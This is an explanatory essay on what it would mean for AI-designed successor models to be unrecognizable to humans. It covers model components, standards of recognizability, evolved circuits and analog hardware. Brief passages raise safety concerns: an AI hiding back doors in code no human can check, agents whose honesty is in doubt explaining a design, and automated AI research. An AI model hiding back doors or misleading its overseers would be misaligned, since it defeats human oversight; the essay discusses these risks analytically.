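# What it would mean for a successor AI design to be unrecognizable

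## The claim, and the parts of an AI system it could refer to

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to build the next ones. Some people at these companies expect this practice to eventually produce successors, meaning AI systems designed mainly by earlier AI systems rather than by people. This prediction is often paired with another, that successors will be alien or unrecognizable to the human researchers who started the line.

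The second prediction matters largely because of alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes alignment in *An Alien Mind* (2026) as getting an AI system to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. Alignment covers whether the system pursues the goal people set for it and whether it keeps to principles such as honesty when its instructions conflict or its situation is new.

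Researchers developed current alignment methods on one family of systems. If a successor falls outside that family, some of those methods may stop working, and which ones would depend on what had become unfamiliar. People who talk about alien successors don't all mean the same thing.

### What people have predicted

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had spent a year on alignment research at OpenAI, set out a detailed version of the claim in 2024, in the chapter *IIIc. Superalignment* of *Situational Awareness*. He compared the systems at the start and end of an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems automate AI research and go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, perhaps in less than a year. He expected the early systems to have architectures similar to today's, and descendants of today's alignment techniques to mostly work on them. The superintelligence at the end "could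 be quite alien". Automated researchers would by then have made advances that would otherwise take a decade or more, so the architectures and training algorithms would be "totally different", possibly with much riskier safety properties.

Aschenbrenner's main example is the chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out as text before it answers. He thought English was very unlikely to be the most efficient medium for reasoning. In his view, a better system would reason entirely in its internal states, and people could no longer read its reasoning as it worked.

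The same chapter also describes several other kinds of strangeness. People would not have designed the system's architecture or its training. Its goals would have come out of a process like natural selection. Its human supervisors would be like first graders supervising people with several doctorates. Each of these could be true without the others. For example, Aschenbrenner imagines a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, and no human rater could tell whether the code has a back door. That system might still run on an architecture that any graduate student in the field could draw.

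In his essay, which OpenAI published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki uses "alien" to describe an AI's mind, writing near the end of "an alien intellect exceeding our own". His argument does not involve an unfamiliar design. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed". People repeat a simple optimization step many times, using an enormous amount of computing power, and this produces a very complex system. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they never reach a full description of the whole. Because this process differs so much from the one that produced human intelligence, he concludes that nobody can assume the result shares human principles.

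All of that, if true, is already true of present models. Pachocki expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development, and he adds in passing that automated research will improve "the computational substrate itself", meaning the hardware. But he treats the new algorithms of recent years as discoveries made on the way to larger scale, and he doesn't predict a break with them. On his account, a successor would be an alien mind even if every engineer at OpenAI knew its design well.

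Jonathan Zittrain, who teaches law and computer science at Harvard, came closer to Aschenbrenner's sense in an October 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* He was describing a disagreement rather than making a forecast. He said some people see large language models as pattern-matchers poorly suited to conceptual leaps, so improvement would have to come from giving existing architectures more speed and memory. Others are convinced that today's systems can draw on enough human ideas to quickly prototype and evaluate systems "that don't look like themselves". His example was a model with better connections to the real world that acts, checks how it did and adapts. That sounds more like a change in how a system learns than in its circuits.

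Zittrain also suggested that if each generation of AI systems can revise what counts as "better", the systems could be quite different after a few generations. He thought the same point showed how hard it is to start such a process, and he dismissed firm timetables.

### The parts of one language model

This section uses Claude, Anthropic's language model, as its example. Outsiders do not know its exact dimensions. According to Stanford HAI's *research and development* chapter, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their most resource-intensive systems. The general design of such models is public, however, and has five parts.

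The lowest layer of an AI system is its chips. They are the substrate, the physical medium that carries out the computation, which is mostly multiplying and adding numbers. Claude runs on chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. All three kinds do the same arithmetic, apart from small rounding differences, so Anthropic can move Claude from one to another without changing the model.

The next part is the architecture, which is the set of operations the system applies, their order, and the memory they use. Claude's is a Transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017 and that all current frontier models use, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two steps. In the first, called attention,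 every token takes in information from the tokens before it. The model computes a list of numbers q for the current token and a list kᵢ for each available token i. The share of attention that goes to token i is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where d is the length of the lists. In the second step, a small network transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one, and the computation runs again with that token added. Anthropic's staff decide the number and width of the layers and which of the many known variants to use.

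The attention formula belongs to the architecture. What the model treats as relevant does not: that depends on the tables of numbers that produce q and k, and these numbers are among the weights. Before training they are random and the model produces gibberish. Training changes them with a rule that, in its simplest form, fits on one line:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and L is the objective, a score of how badly the model does on the training data. For each weight, ∇L(θ) gives the direction in which L rises and how steeply, and η is a small step size. Each update therefore moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers L. This rule is the learning algorithm, gradient descent. Mathematicians and computer scientists developed it long before anyone built a language model, and AI companies use refinements of it.

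The data and the objective determine what L measures. In the first and largest phase of training, L is the average of −log p over a huge body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Later phases use other data and other scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training reinforces the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer is right. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits this method with much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics. The companies' staff choose the data and write the objectives, but AI already does part of the grading. Pachocki notes that when training rewards a model for acting in line with a written specification of good conduct, the evaluator is usually another AI.

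Training produces θ, the trained weights, which determine what the finished network does. Nobody chose these weights. Everything else (code, architecture, learning algorithm, data, objective) comes from decisions people made before training began, and together these decisions make up the recipe. Pachocki's "grown more than designed" refers to the weights, while Aschenbrenner's "totally different" refers to the recipe.

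Each part can change while most of the others stay the same. Engineers could in principle run Claude's existing weights on a machine that computes with light. They could replace attention with another operation and keep the chips, the data and gradient descent. They could keep the Transformer and adjust its weights by some rule other than gradient descent. Or they could repeat the same training from a different random start, which would produce different weights for the same kind of system. Changing the training objective also leaves the kind of system the same, but it can change the system's behaviour a great deal. For example, the reasoning models that OpenAI began to develop in 2023 came from further training that led pretrained models to form their own chains of thought.

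These parts are not fully separate. Weights work only in the architecture they were trained in, so a new architecture always needs new weights, and the available chips influence which architectures anyone can afford to train. Still, someone who calls a successor unrecognizable tells us very little unless they say which part they mean.

### How much of the design work AI systems do now

Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In June 2026 it wrote that it had not reached this point. Its evidence showed that Claude did best when a person had set the goal. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025,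 and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. These gains make training faster but don't change the kind of system it produces.

In a more open-ended trial, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem in AI safety. Anthropic measured success as the share recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

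Anthropic also reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code came out in February 2025. Engineers direct and review that work, and Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

The closest thing to an outside check came on 5 November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR takes no payment for such work, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported, though AI companies give it access to their models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks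 about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The staff told METR that most of that help was assistance to human researchers rather than fully autonomous work, although METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarized METR's view as being that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

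Infobae lists two weaknesses in the estimate that METR itself raised. The index behind it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the difference. Salvaggio emphasizes the first, arguing that companies now train models on the kind of task a program can check, and that progress on those tasks may not extend to the rest of research. He cites *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses and recognizing that an approach had failed.

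All of these figures measure speed or share of labour, not how far a new design departs from the old one, so better data of the same kind would not show whether a successor was unrecognizable. A company could double its pace through hundreds of small adjustments to a Transformer or through a single replacement for it. Small adjustments seem more likely, since Anthropic describes AI research as usually incremental, with ideas on the scale of the Transformer arriving years apart. Outsiders cannot confirm this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended withholding exactly what is driving the speedup, saying that it is commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

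### Four readings

The prediction that successors will be unrecognizable can mean any of the following:

- The successor's computation takes place in a physical medium other than digital chips, such as analog circuits or light.
- Experience changes the successor's internal parameters by a rule unlike the one that trains present models.
- The successor arranges its computation in a way that matches neither the Transformer nor any other architecture people know.
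- The successor is a familiar kind of system, and no one understands how its details produce what it does.

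## What it means to recognize a design

Each of the four readings names a part of the successor that has become unfamiliar, but none of them specifies what people can no longer do. An engineer who opens up a strange machine might be unable to name its type. Or she might name it at once and have no idea why it works. "Unrecognizable" could describe either situation. Most uses of the word seem to appeal to one of four standards:

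- Classification: an expert can say what kind of system it is.
- Explanation: an expert can say why the design works.
- Prediction: an expert can say what the system will do in new conditions.
- Method transfer: tools built for earlier systems still work on this one.

A design can meet some of these and fail others. A conventional chess program lists the legal moves, the replies to each move, the replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the resulting positions with a formula that its programmers wrote, and it picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. A computer science student can classify this program and explain why it plays well, but she can't predict its next move, because with about 30 legal moves in each position, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) means about 30⁶, or 729 million, positions. She can still safely predict that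 the program will beat her. So anyone who claims that a system is unpredictable needs to specify whether they mean its individual actions or its overall results.

People can predict the effect of inhaled anaesthetics but can't explain it. Chemists know exactly what the molecules are, and an anaesthetist can choose a concentration that will keep a patient unconscious through an operation. But scientists still don't agree on how these gases produce unconsciousness, even though doctors have used them since the 1840s.

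Whether a tool still works on a new design depends as much on the tool as on the design. Someone who tests a chess program by playing against it needs only its moves, so she can test a neural network the same way. But if she checks the program by reading its scoring formula, she will find no such formula in a network that learned to score positions from its own games. Alignment researchers use both tools that need only a system's behavior and tools that depend on how it works inside.

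### Who is looking, when, and for how long

The same design can be clear to one person and obscure to another. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, gives the example of a bank that tells an applicant only that "the system has decided", even though the bank could find out the reasons. Müller calls this "shallow opacity" and treats it as a matter of power rather than technology. A successor could likewise be unrecognizable to outside researchers but ordinary to the engineers at the company that owns it, if the company publishes nothing about its architecture.

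In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys defines opacity relative to an observer and a time. A process is epistemically opaque relative to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Roughly, these are the steps X would need to know to judge the result. Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to X, a stronger condition, if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

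Only the weaker definition includes the time t. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity depends on what X has learned so far, so a process that is opaque to X today may be transparent later. Essential opacity depends only on X's capacities, which San Pedro takes as fixed. He also argues that opacity comes in degrees, since two people can know different amounts about the same process.

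Humphreys thought that computer simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to follow. By that test the chess program is essentially opaque too, even though a student can explain it. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, attributes such problems to the phrase "epistemically relevant elements". A scientist can know the elements if they are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at one moment, because there are few of them, but nobody can know them all if each is a single addition, though it is doubtful that every addition matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition is close to the standard of explanation and makes the chess program much less opaque than Humphreys's does.

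### Three claims of different strength, and help from other AI systems

"Nobody can recognize this design" might mean that experts didn't recognize it at first sight, that they didn't understand it after years of work, or that no human could ever understand it. These claims need very different evidence, and help from other AI systems affects each differently.

First impressions are a weak guide to what people can eventually understand. The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues use a program called MELVIN to find new experiments in quantum physics. According to Scientific American, they needed days or even weeks to understand MELVIN's designs, but once they understood one of its solutions, they could generalize it immediately. Their later program, THESEUS, is orders of magnitude faster, and they can understand its output almost at once. How strange a machine-made design looks therefore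 depends partly on how the program presents it.

An AI system that designs a successor could likewise label the parts and write documentation for human readers, though it is less certain that it would. Humphreys distinguishes fully automated science from a "hybrid" situation, in which machines do part of the science and people use the results. In the hybrid situation, people build models to suit both computers and human readers. If no person needs to read the design, that reason to keep it readable disappears.

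The claim that experts failed to understand a design after years of work is stronger, but "years" is a measure of human labour. AI agents might run the same experiments in weeks. People would then have to decide whether to believe the agents' explanation. They could partly test it by disabling a part of the system and checking whether the result is what the explanation implies. This check is less reassuring if the system has billions of parts and the agents choose which ones to test, or if the agents' own honesty is in doubt.

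The claim that no human could ever understand a design is the hardest to establish, since a long record of failure doesn't prove that success is impossible. Humphreys accepts that the link between a model and its application would no longer be opaque if mathematicians found exact solutions for a model that people now have to simulate. Müller uses the term "deep opacity" for cases that even the best experts cannot resolve, but his examples concern data. Nobody can know everything that a set of records might reveal when combined with other records or analyzed with a method not yet invented. An AI assistant would presumably face the same limit.

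If a design were beyond unaided human understanding, AI help might make that matter less. Beisbart recounts a dispute over Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Their proof used a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could not survey the proof, because nobody could check it by hand. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration, with a computer's help. If Teller is right, people could use AI systems to survey a successor. They might then have good grounds to predict that it will never take a certain action, without being able to explain why.

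### Adrian Thompson's circuit

In 1996, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the better ones) to configure a physical chip. The resulting small electronic circuit is one of the best-documented cases of a strange design found by a machine. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment in detail.

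The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of 64 × 64 cells that engineers can rewire by changing bits in its memory. These bits set which logical function each cell computes and how it connects to its four neighbours. Thompson used only a 10 × 10 corner, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock, or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson provided none of these. The cells respond within a few billionths of a second, roughly 100,000 times faster than the waves, and many people thought the task was impossible.

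The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A desktop computer loaded each string onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the string on how much the average output voltage differed between the tones. It copied the best string into the next generation unchanged. It produced the other 49 by combining parent strings, favoring high scorers, and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each. None of the original 50 could do the task. Around generation 2,550, the best circuit was producing waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages. The full 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

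To find which cells the circuit needed, Thompson then had a program freeze randomly chosen cells to a constant value, one at a time, and leave each one frozen if the circuit's score didn't drop. He concluded that the circuit used only 32 cells. He also found cells that he couldn't freeze without harming performance, although no connected path led from them to the output. Freezing one of these in the top-left corner had a small effect, such as stray pulses. Freezing another, at the bottom right, severely degraded the circuit, even though no neighbouring cell used its function's output. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

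The circuit also depended on the temperature and on the particular piece of silicon. It worked perfectly over the roughly 10°C range that the chip was exposed to during the search. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones became unsteady. When he loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, the previously best circuit scored about 7% lower, though another came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance at the new position was perfect again. In later tests on another chip of the same model, the circuit worked less well but did not fail completely.

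Researchers who went back to the circuit explained much of its behaviour. They drew it as an ordinary logic diagram, which implied that most of it would settle into a fixed state within 20 billionths of a second after the input went high. Their measurements matched this, and they found no activity anywhere in the circuit for the rest of the pulse. Yet within 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, the output correctly reflected how long it had lasted. When the pulse ended, one group of cells started to oscillate in a way that depended on the pulse's length, and other cells turned the difference into a steady voltage. The unconnected cells lay on or beside the path of these signals and slightly changed the signals' delays.

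The researchers could not identify what stored the length of the pulse while the circuit was inactive. Bird and Layzell describe it in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* as a subtle analogue property, possibly parasitic capacitance, the small, unintended electric charge that wires and components hold. Neither a simulation nor a copy made from separate chips reproduced the behaviour.

How recognizable the circuit is depends on the standard. Thompson could classify it as an analogue system that changes continuously in time, built from parts the manufacturer intended as logic gates. An engineer who had seen only the chip's data sheet would probably have wrongly called it a digital circuit. If the standard is explanation, the circuit was unrecognizable when Thompson published his paper and is partly recognizable today, because the later work explains the processing but not the timing.

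The circuit's behavior was easier to predict than to explain. Thompson measured how the output varied with frequency and found that heating or cooling moved the whole response curve to one side. He could use that curve without knowing the mechanism behind it. But to learn how the circuit would behave on a new piece of silicon, he had to load it and test it. The later researchers thought a fault was very unlikely to build up over time, because the circuit returns to the same logic state each time the input goes high.

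Whether each method transferred depended on what it assumed about the circuit. Simulation failed because it left out whatever physical effect produced the timing. The logic diagram worked for only some parts of the circuit. Freezing cells, watching the output on an oscilloscope and measuring power consumption all worked, because none of these requires the circuit to behave like digital logic.

The chip was a commercial product that its makers understood well, and Thompson calls his search procedure basically conventional. The design was strange because the search scored circuits only on their output, so it could keep any physical effect that raised the score. Human designers, by contrast, divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can reason about it.

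### The oscillator that was a radio

Thompson knew what his circuit did, but Bird and Layzell describe a later experiment in which high scores hid what some of the circuits were doing. Layzell wanted an evolutionary algorithm to build a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own steady, repeating signal, from ten transistors and no capacitors. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so he also rewarded strong output, even when it was only noise. Ten of his 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

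Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only weak signals whose frequency changed rapidly. The metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and the circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. These waves happened to stay stable for the two thousandths of a second that the scoring program sampled.

By the four standards, the radios and the real oscillators had opposite problems. The scoring program had in effect misclassified the radios, but Bird and Layzell could explain the radios in familiar terms once they realized what they were. The real oscillators were what Layzell had asked for, but he and Bird had difficulty working out how they functioned. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type changed the output frequency by as much as 30%, and the circuits did not oscillate in simulation.

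Layzell also found circuits that depended on objects nobody had counted as part of the design. In earlier experiments, some worked only while his oscilloscope was plugged in, because they used it as a path to ground. Some of the later oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Someone who studied only the transistors and their connections could not have predicted either failure.

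### A grid of parts and standards

The table gives a question for each combination of part and standard. A "no" means that the part is unrecognizable by that standard.

| Part of the system | Classification | Explanation | Prediction | Method transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate | Can an engineer say which physical process does the computing? | Can she say why that process gives correct results? | Can she say how heat, wear or a second copy of the device will change the results? | Can people still copy the system's numbers and rerun it exactly? |
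| Learning algorithm | Can a researcher state the rule that changes the system's parameters? | Can he say why the rule produces a capable system? | Can he say what training on different data will do? | Can people still correct the system by the training methods they use now? |
| Architecture | Can a researcher list the operations, their order and the memory they use? | Can she say why this arrangement beats the alternatives? | Can she say how a larger version will perform? | Do tools for reading a Transformer's internal states work here? |
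| Trained weights | Can an expert say what kind of task the network performs? | Can he say which internal steps produce a given answer? | Can he say how the network will act in situations unlike its training? | Do tools fitted to an earlier network's weights work on these? |

Some of the answers are already "no" for present systems, or close to it. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that even a neural network's designers, who have full access to the learning process, may not understand how it learns. The designers can write down the update rule and still not understand how the weights develop under it. Stein and Raidl call this "learning opacity" and distinguish it from not knowing which real-world patterns the finished network encodes, which belongs to the bottom row. They argue that some learning opacity may be irreducible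 because it comes from features, such as sensitivity to the random starting weights, that can't be removed without fundamentally changing how networks learn.

Anyone making a forecast about successors therefore has to specify which answers will get worse. Aschenbrenner's prediction of "totally different" architectures and training algorithms doesn't specify which standard they would fail, because an architecture could be new to everyone and still take a graduate student only a week to learn.

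A testable prediction that a successor design will be unrecognizable would name the observer, the date and the amount of study. For example, someone could predict that in 2030 outside researchers with full access to a successor's code and six months to study it will be unable to explain why its architecture outperforms a Transformer that cost the same to train. That prediction could be correct even if the researchers classified the architecture on the first day.

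## A new physical substrate

Of the four changes, a new substrate can matter least to a language model, though it may sound the most alien. Kleiner (2024) explains why in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*. Every ordinary processor has an instruction set architecture, a specification of the operations it can carry out. Programs refer only to that specification, and chip designers can meet it with whatever circuits they like. Any processor that offers the right operations can therefore run Claude's weights, and the people who trained Claude don't need to know how the processor's circuits work.

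### Moving a model between digital chips

The results differ slightly from chip to chip because chips round as they add, and different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100 and then adds 0.4 again, it rounds back to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia chip, with the models always choosing the most probable token. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of the problems.

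Those figures make the change look bigger than it is. At a typical token, the models gave their first choice at least 50 times the probability of their second, and changing the chip typically altered that ratio by less than 7%. The change could reverse the choice only where two tokens were almost tied, but once one token differs, the rest of the text can differ too. These differences sometimes affect test scores. Cooper and colleagues report that *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy varied by up to 9% across hardware and software setups on AIME 2024, a set of only 30 mathematics problems.

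Engineers can remove nearly all of this variation. Cooper and colleagues made every chip do the additions in the model's largest calculations in the same order. The texts then all matched across the three chips in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and in the twelfth they differed on only one problem.

### Multiple realizability

Philosophers discussed this independence from hardware long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines multiple realizability as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realize a single mental kind. Polger's *Multiple Realizability* (2024) traces the thesis to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and mollusks can all be hungry or in pain, although they are unlikely to share one kind of brain state. Software became the standard analogy. Many kinds of computer can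 copy a file, although no single physical process happens in all of them.

If the thesis holds for AI systems, a new substrate alone would make only the hardware unrecognizable. A successor that computed with light would have the same architecture and weights as its digital counterpart, so a researcher would understand the two equally well.

The main recent objection is that real cases of multiple realization are rarer than philosophers assumed. A real case needs the same function in two systems that differ physically in a relevant way. Polger's example is ferrets whose optic nerves scientists redirected to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, but skeptics denied that this was vision in a new medium. They replied that the function was not quite the same, because the ferrets saw much worse than ordinary ones, and that the tissue was not different enough,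 because the auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex.

A model can move between Nvidia's and Google's processors because, although their circuits differ, their designers built both to do similar arithmetic. Its ability to move between them is therefore weak evidence that it could move to a medium not built for exact arithmetic.

### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural network research, described hardware for which the software analogy fails. Kleiner quotes the main passages. Hinton wrote that the knowledge in a present computer's weights is "immortal" because the same weights run on any copy of the hardware. He contrasted this with a system that learns by exploiting unknown properties of its own hardware, such as irregular connections and parts that respond unevenly. The weights it learns "are only useful for that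 specific hardware instance". Hinton called this mortal computation because what the system has learned is lost when the device breaks.

Analog hardware is attractive because it could use less energy. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) summarizes Hinton's hope that it would let people train much larger networks with much less power. *ROMER* (2026) describes the usual design, a grid of memory cells in which each cell stores one weight as an electrical conductance. The chip applies each input as a voltage. The current through a cell is the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on one wire add up, so the total current on the wire is the weighted sum the network needs. The circuit therefore multiplies and adds in one step. But manufacturing is imprecise, so no cell has exactly the conductance it was set to.

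A network with two weights is enough to show the consequence. Suppose a device should accept a case when its output is positive and reject it when the output is negative. Device A's first cell is 10% too strong and its second is 10% too weak. Training device A produces the settings 0.5 and −0.5. Someone then copies these settings to device B, whose cells have the opposite flaws, and gives both devices the inputs 1 and 1.

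| Where the settings run | Actual strength of the two cells | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Device A, which learned them | 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.55 − 0.45 = +0.10, accept |
| Device B | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, reject |
| An exact digital simulation | 1 and 1 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, no decision |

An engineer who had measured all four cells could correct the copy by changing device B's settings to about 0.611 and −0.409, which give A's answer. But a large model has billions of weights, and the strength of each cell can change with temperature and age. Thompson's evolved circuit was mortal in this sense, since it worked less well on a second chip of the same type.

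Real devices are also noisy. Ning, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *General-Purpose Photonic Computing Primitive for Contemporary Artificial Intelligence*, model the output of each computing cell on their optical chip as the correct answer plus a fixed error and a random error. If device A's output had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the device would reject this case in about 2% of runs.

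The owner of device A lacks three things that digital hardware provides and that tests and inspections of present models often use together. The first is exact copying. A file of A's settings is not a backup of A, and if A breaks, the best the owner can do may be to train a new device to imitate A's recorded outputs. The second is full read-out. An inspector who saw the settings 0.5 and −0.5 would think the two inputs count equally, but A gives more weight to the first. A digital chip also holds every intermediate result as a number in memory, while an analog chip has currents or light that someone must measure. Ning and colleagues put the effective precision of their hardware at just over 5 bits, or about 32 distinguishable levels. The third is repeatability. An engineer who sees a strange answer can't be sure of getting it again from the same input.

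It isn't clear how deep this loss goes. Kleiner notes two ways to read Hinton. On the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that an outside programmer doesn't fully know. Better measurement would then make copying possible again, so the opacity is the kind that depends on who is observing and when. On the second, the hardware does something beyond ordinary digital computation, and no list of measured strengths would fully capture it. The two-cell example fits the first reading, except for the noise.

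Analog hardware also doesn't have to be mortal. Ning and colleagues measured their chip's flaws, trained the network in a digital simulation that included them, and loaded the resulting weights onto the chip, so the master copy was an ordinary file. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) comes closer to Hinton's idea. It describes training small classifiers with physical memory arrays in the loop, partly using a learning algorithm that Hinton had proposed for such hardware. Whether a successor's weights were mortal would therefore depend on both its hardware and how its designers trained it.

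### Where non-standard hardware stands

Papers from 2025 and 2026 describe small language models, or parts of them, on photonic, neuromorphic and analog in-memory chips. By comparison, some openly published language models have a trillion parameters or more. Work on thermodynamic computers is at an earlier stage.

Photonic chips compute with light. The review *Integrated photonic neuromorphic computing* (2025) describes a processor from the same year that ran BERT, a Transformer that reads text rather than writing it. Versions of BERT range from about 4 million to 340 million parameters. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports a system that used light for the main matrix operations of a four-layer BERT. It sorted news stories into four categories with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 93.0% for the electronic version. Ning and colleagues ran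 a 25.8-million-parameter model that writes text, but they used light for only two of the multiplications inside attention and digital processors for everything else. The text stayed on topic, though it wandered and contained factual and grammatical errors, which the researchers attribute to the model's size and limited training data.

Neuromorphic chips borrow features from brains, such as units that store their own state and work only when a signal arrives. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip. They implemented a single block on one chip and estimated that the whole model would generate 41.5 tokens a second, against roughly 13 to 15 for Transformers of similar size on a small Nvidia device. Loihi 2 is digital, so people can copy the weights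 exactly. The larger change was to the architecture. To suit the chip, the researchers chose a model that replaces attention with a recurrent unit and restricts the weights in its main matrices to three values.

Analog in-memory chips are the closest to the two-cell example. *Scaling Up Analog CIM* (2026) cites a demonstration on such a chip of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT whose layers share their weights. Work on handling analog errors uses larger models. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) kept a model's pretrained weights fixed and trained a small set of extra weights to compensate for the hardware's errors. They tested this with noisy multiplication on Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, but that doesn't show that an analog chip can hold a model that large. One obstacle is density. The memory block in *3D-NAND-CIM* (2026)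 holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, so 8 billion weights would take up nearly 1,700 square millimetres, about twice the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece.

Thermodynamic computers are the furthest from running a language model. In *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic*, Kamal and Pedram (2026) describe them as letting random physical fluctuations carry out a computation and reading the result as an average over time. Their own design borrows that read-out to generate images. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) estimates an energy saving of more than ten-million-fold for one small task, but the trained machine was a digital model, and a hardware version might need retraining.

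The first successors are therefore unlikely to run on an exotic substrate, unless automated research speeds up hardware development far more than it has so far. Most of these projects also try to reproduce a network that people have already designed on new hardware, so an expert could still classify the result at once.

### Chips that AI systems design

Pachocki expects automated research to improve the hardware, but that doesn't require a new medium. AI systems already design parts of ordinary chips, and some of those parts look very strange. The best-known examples come from a Princeton group led by the electrical engineer Kaushik Sengupta, which published AI-designed wireless chips in December 2024. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, the AI produced in hours designs that would have taken people weeks. "Humans cannot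 really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

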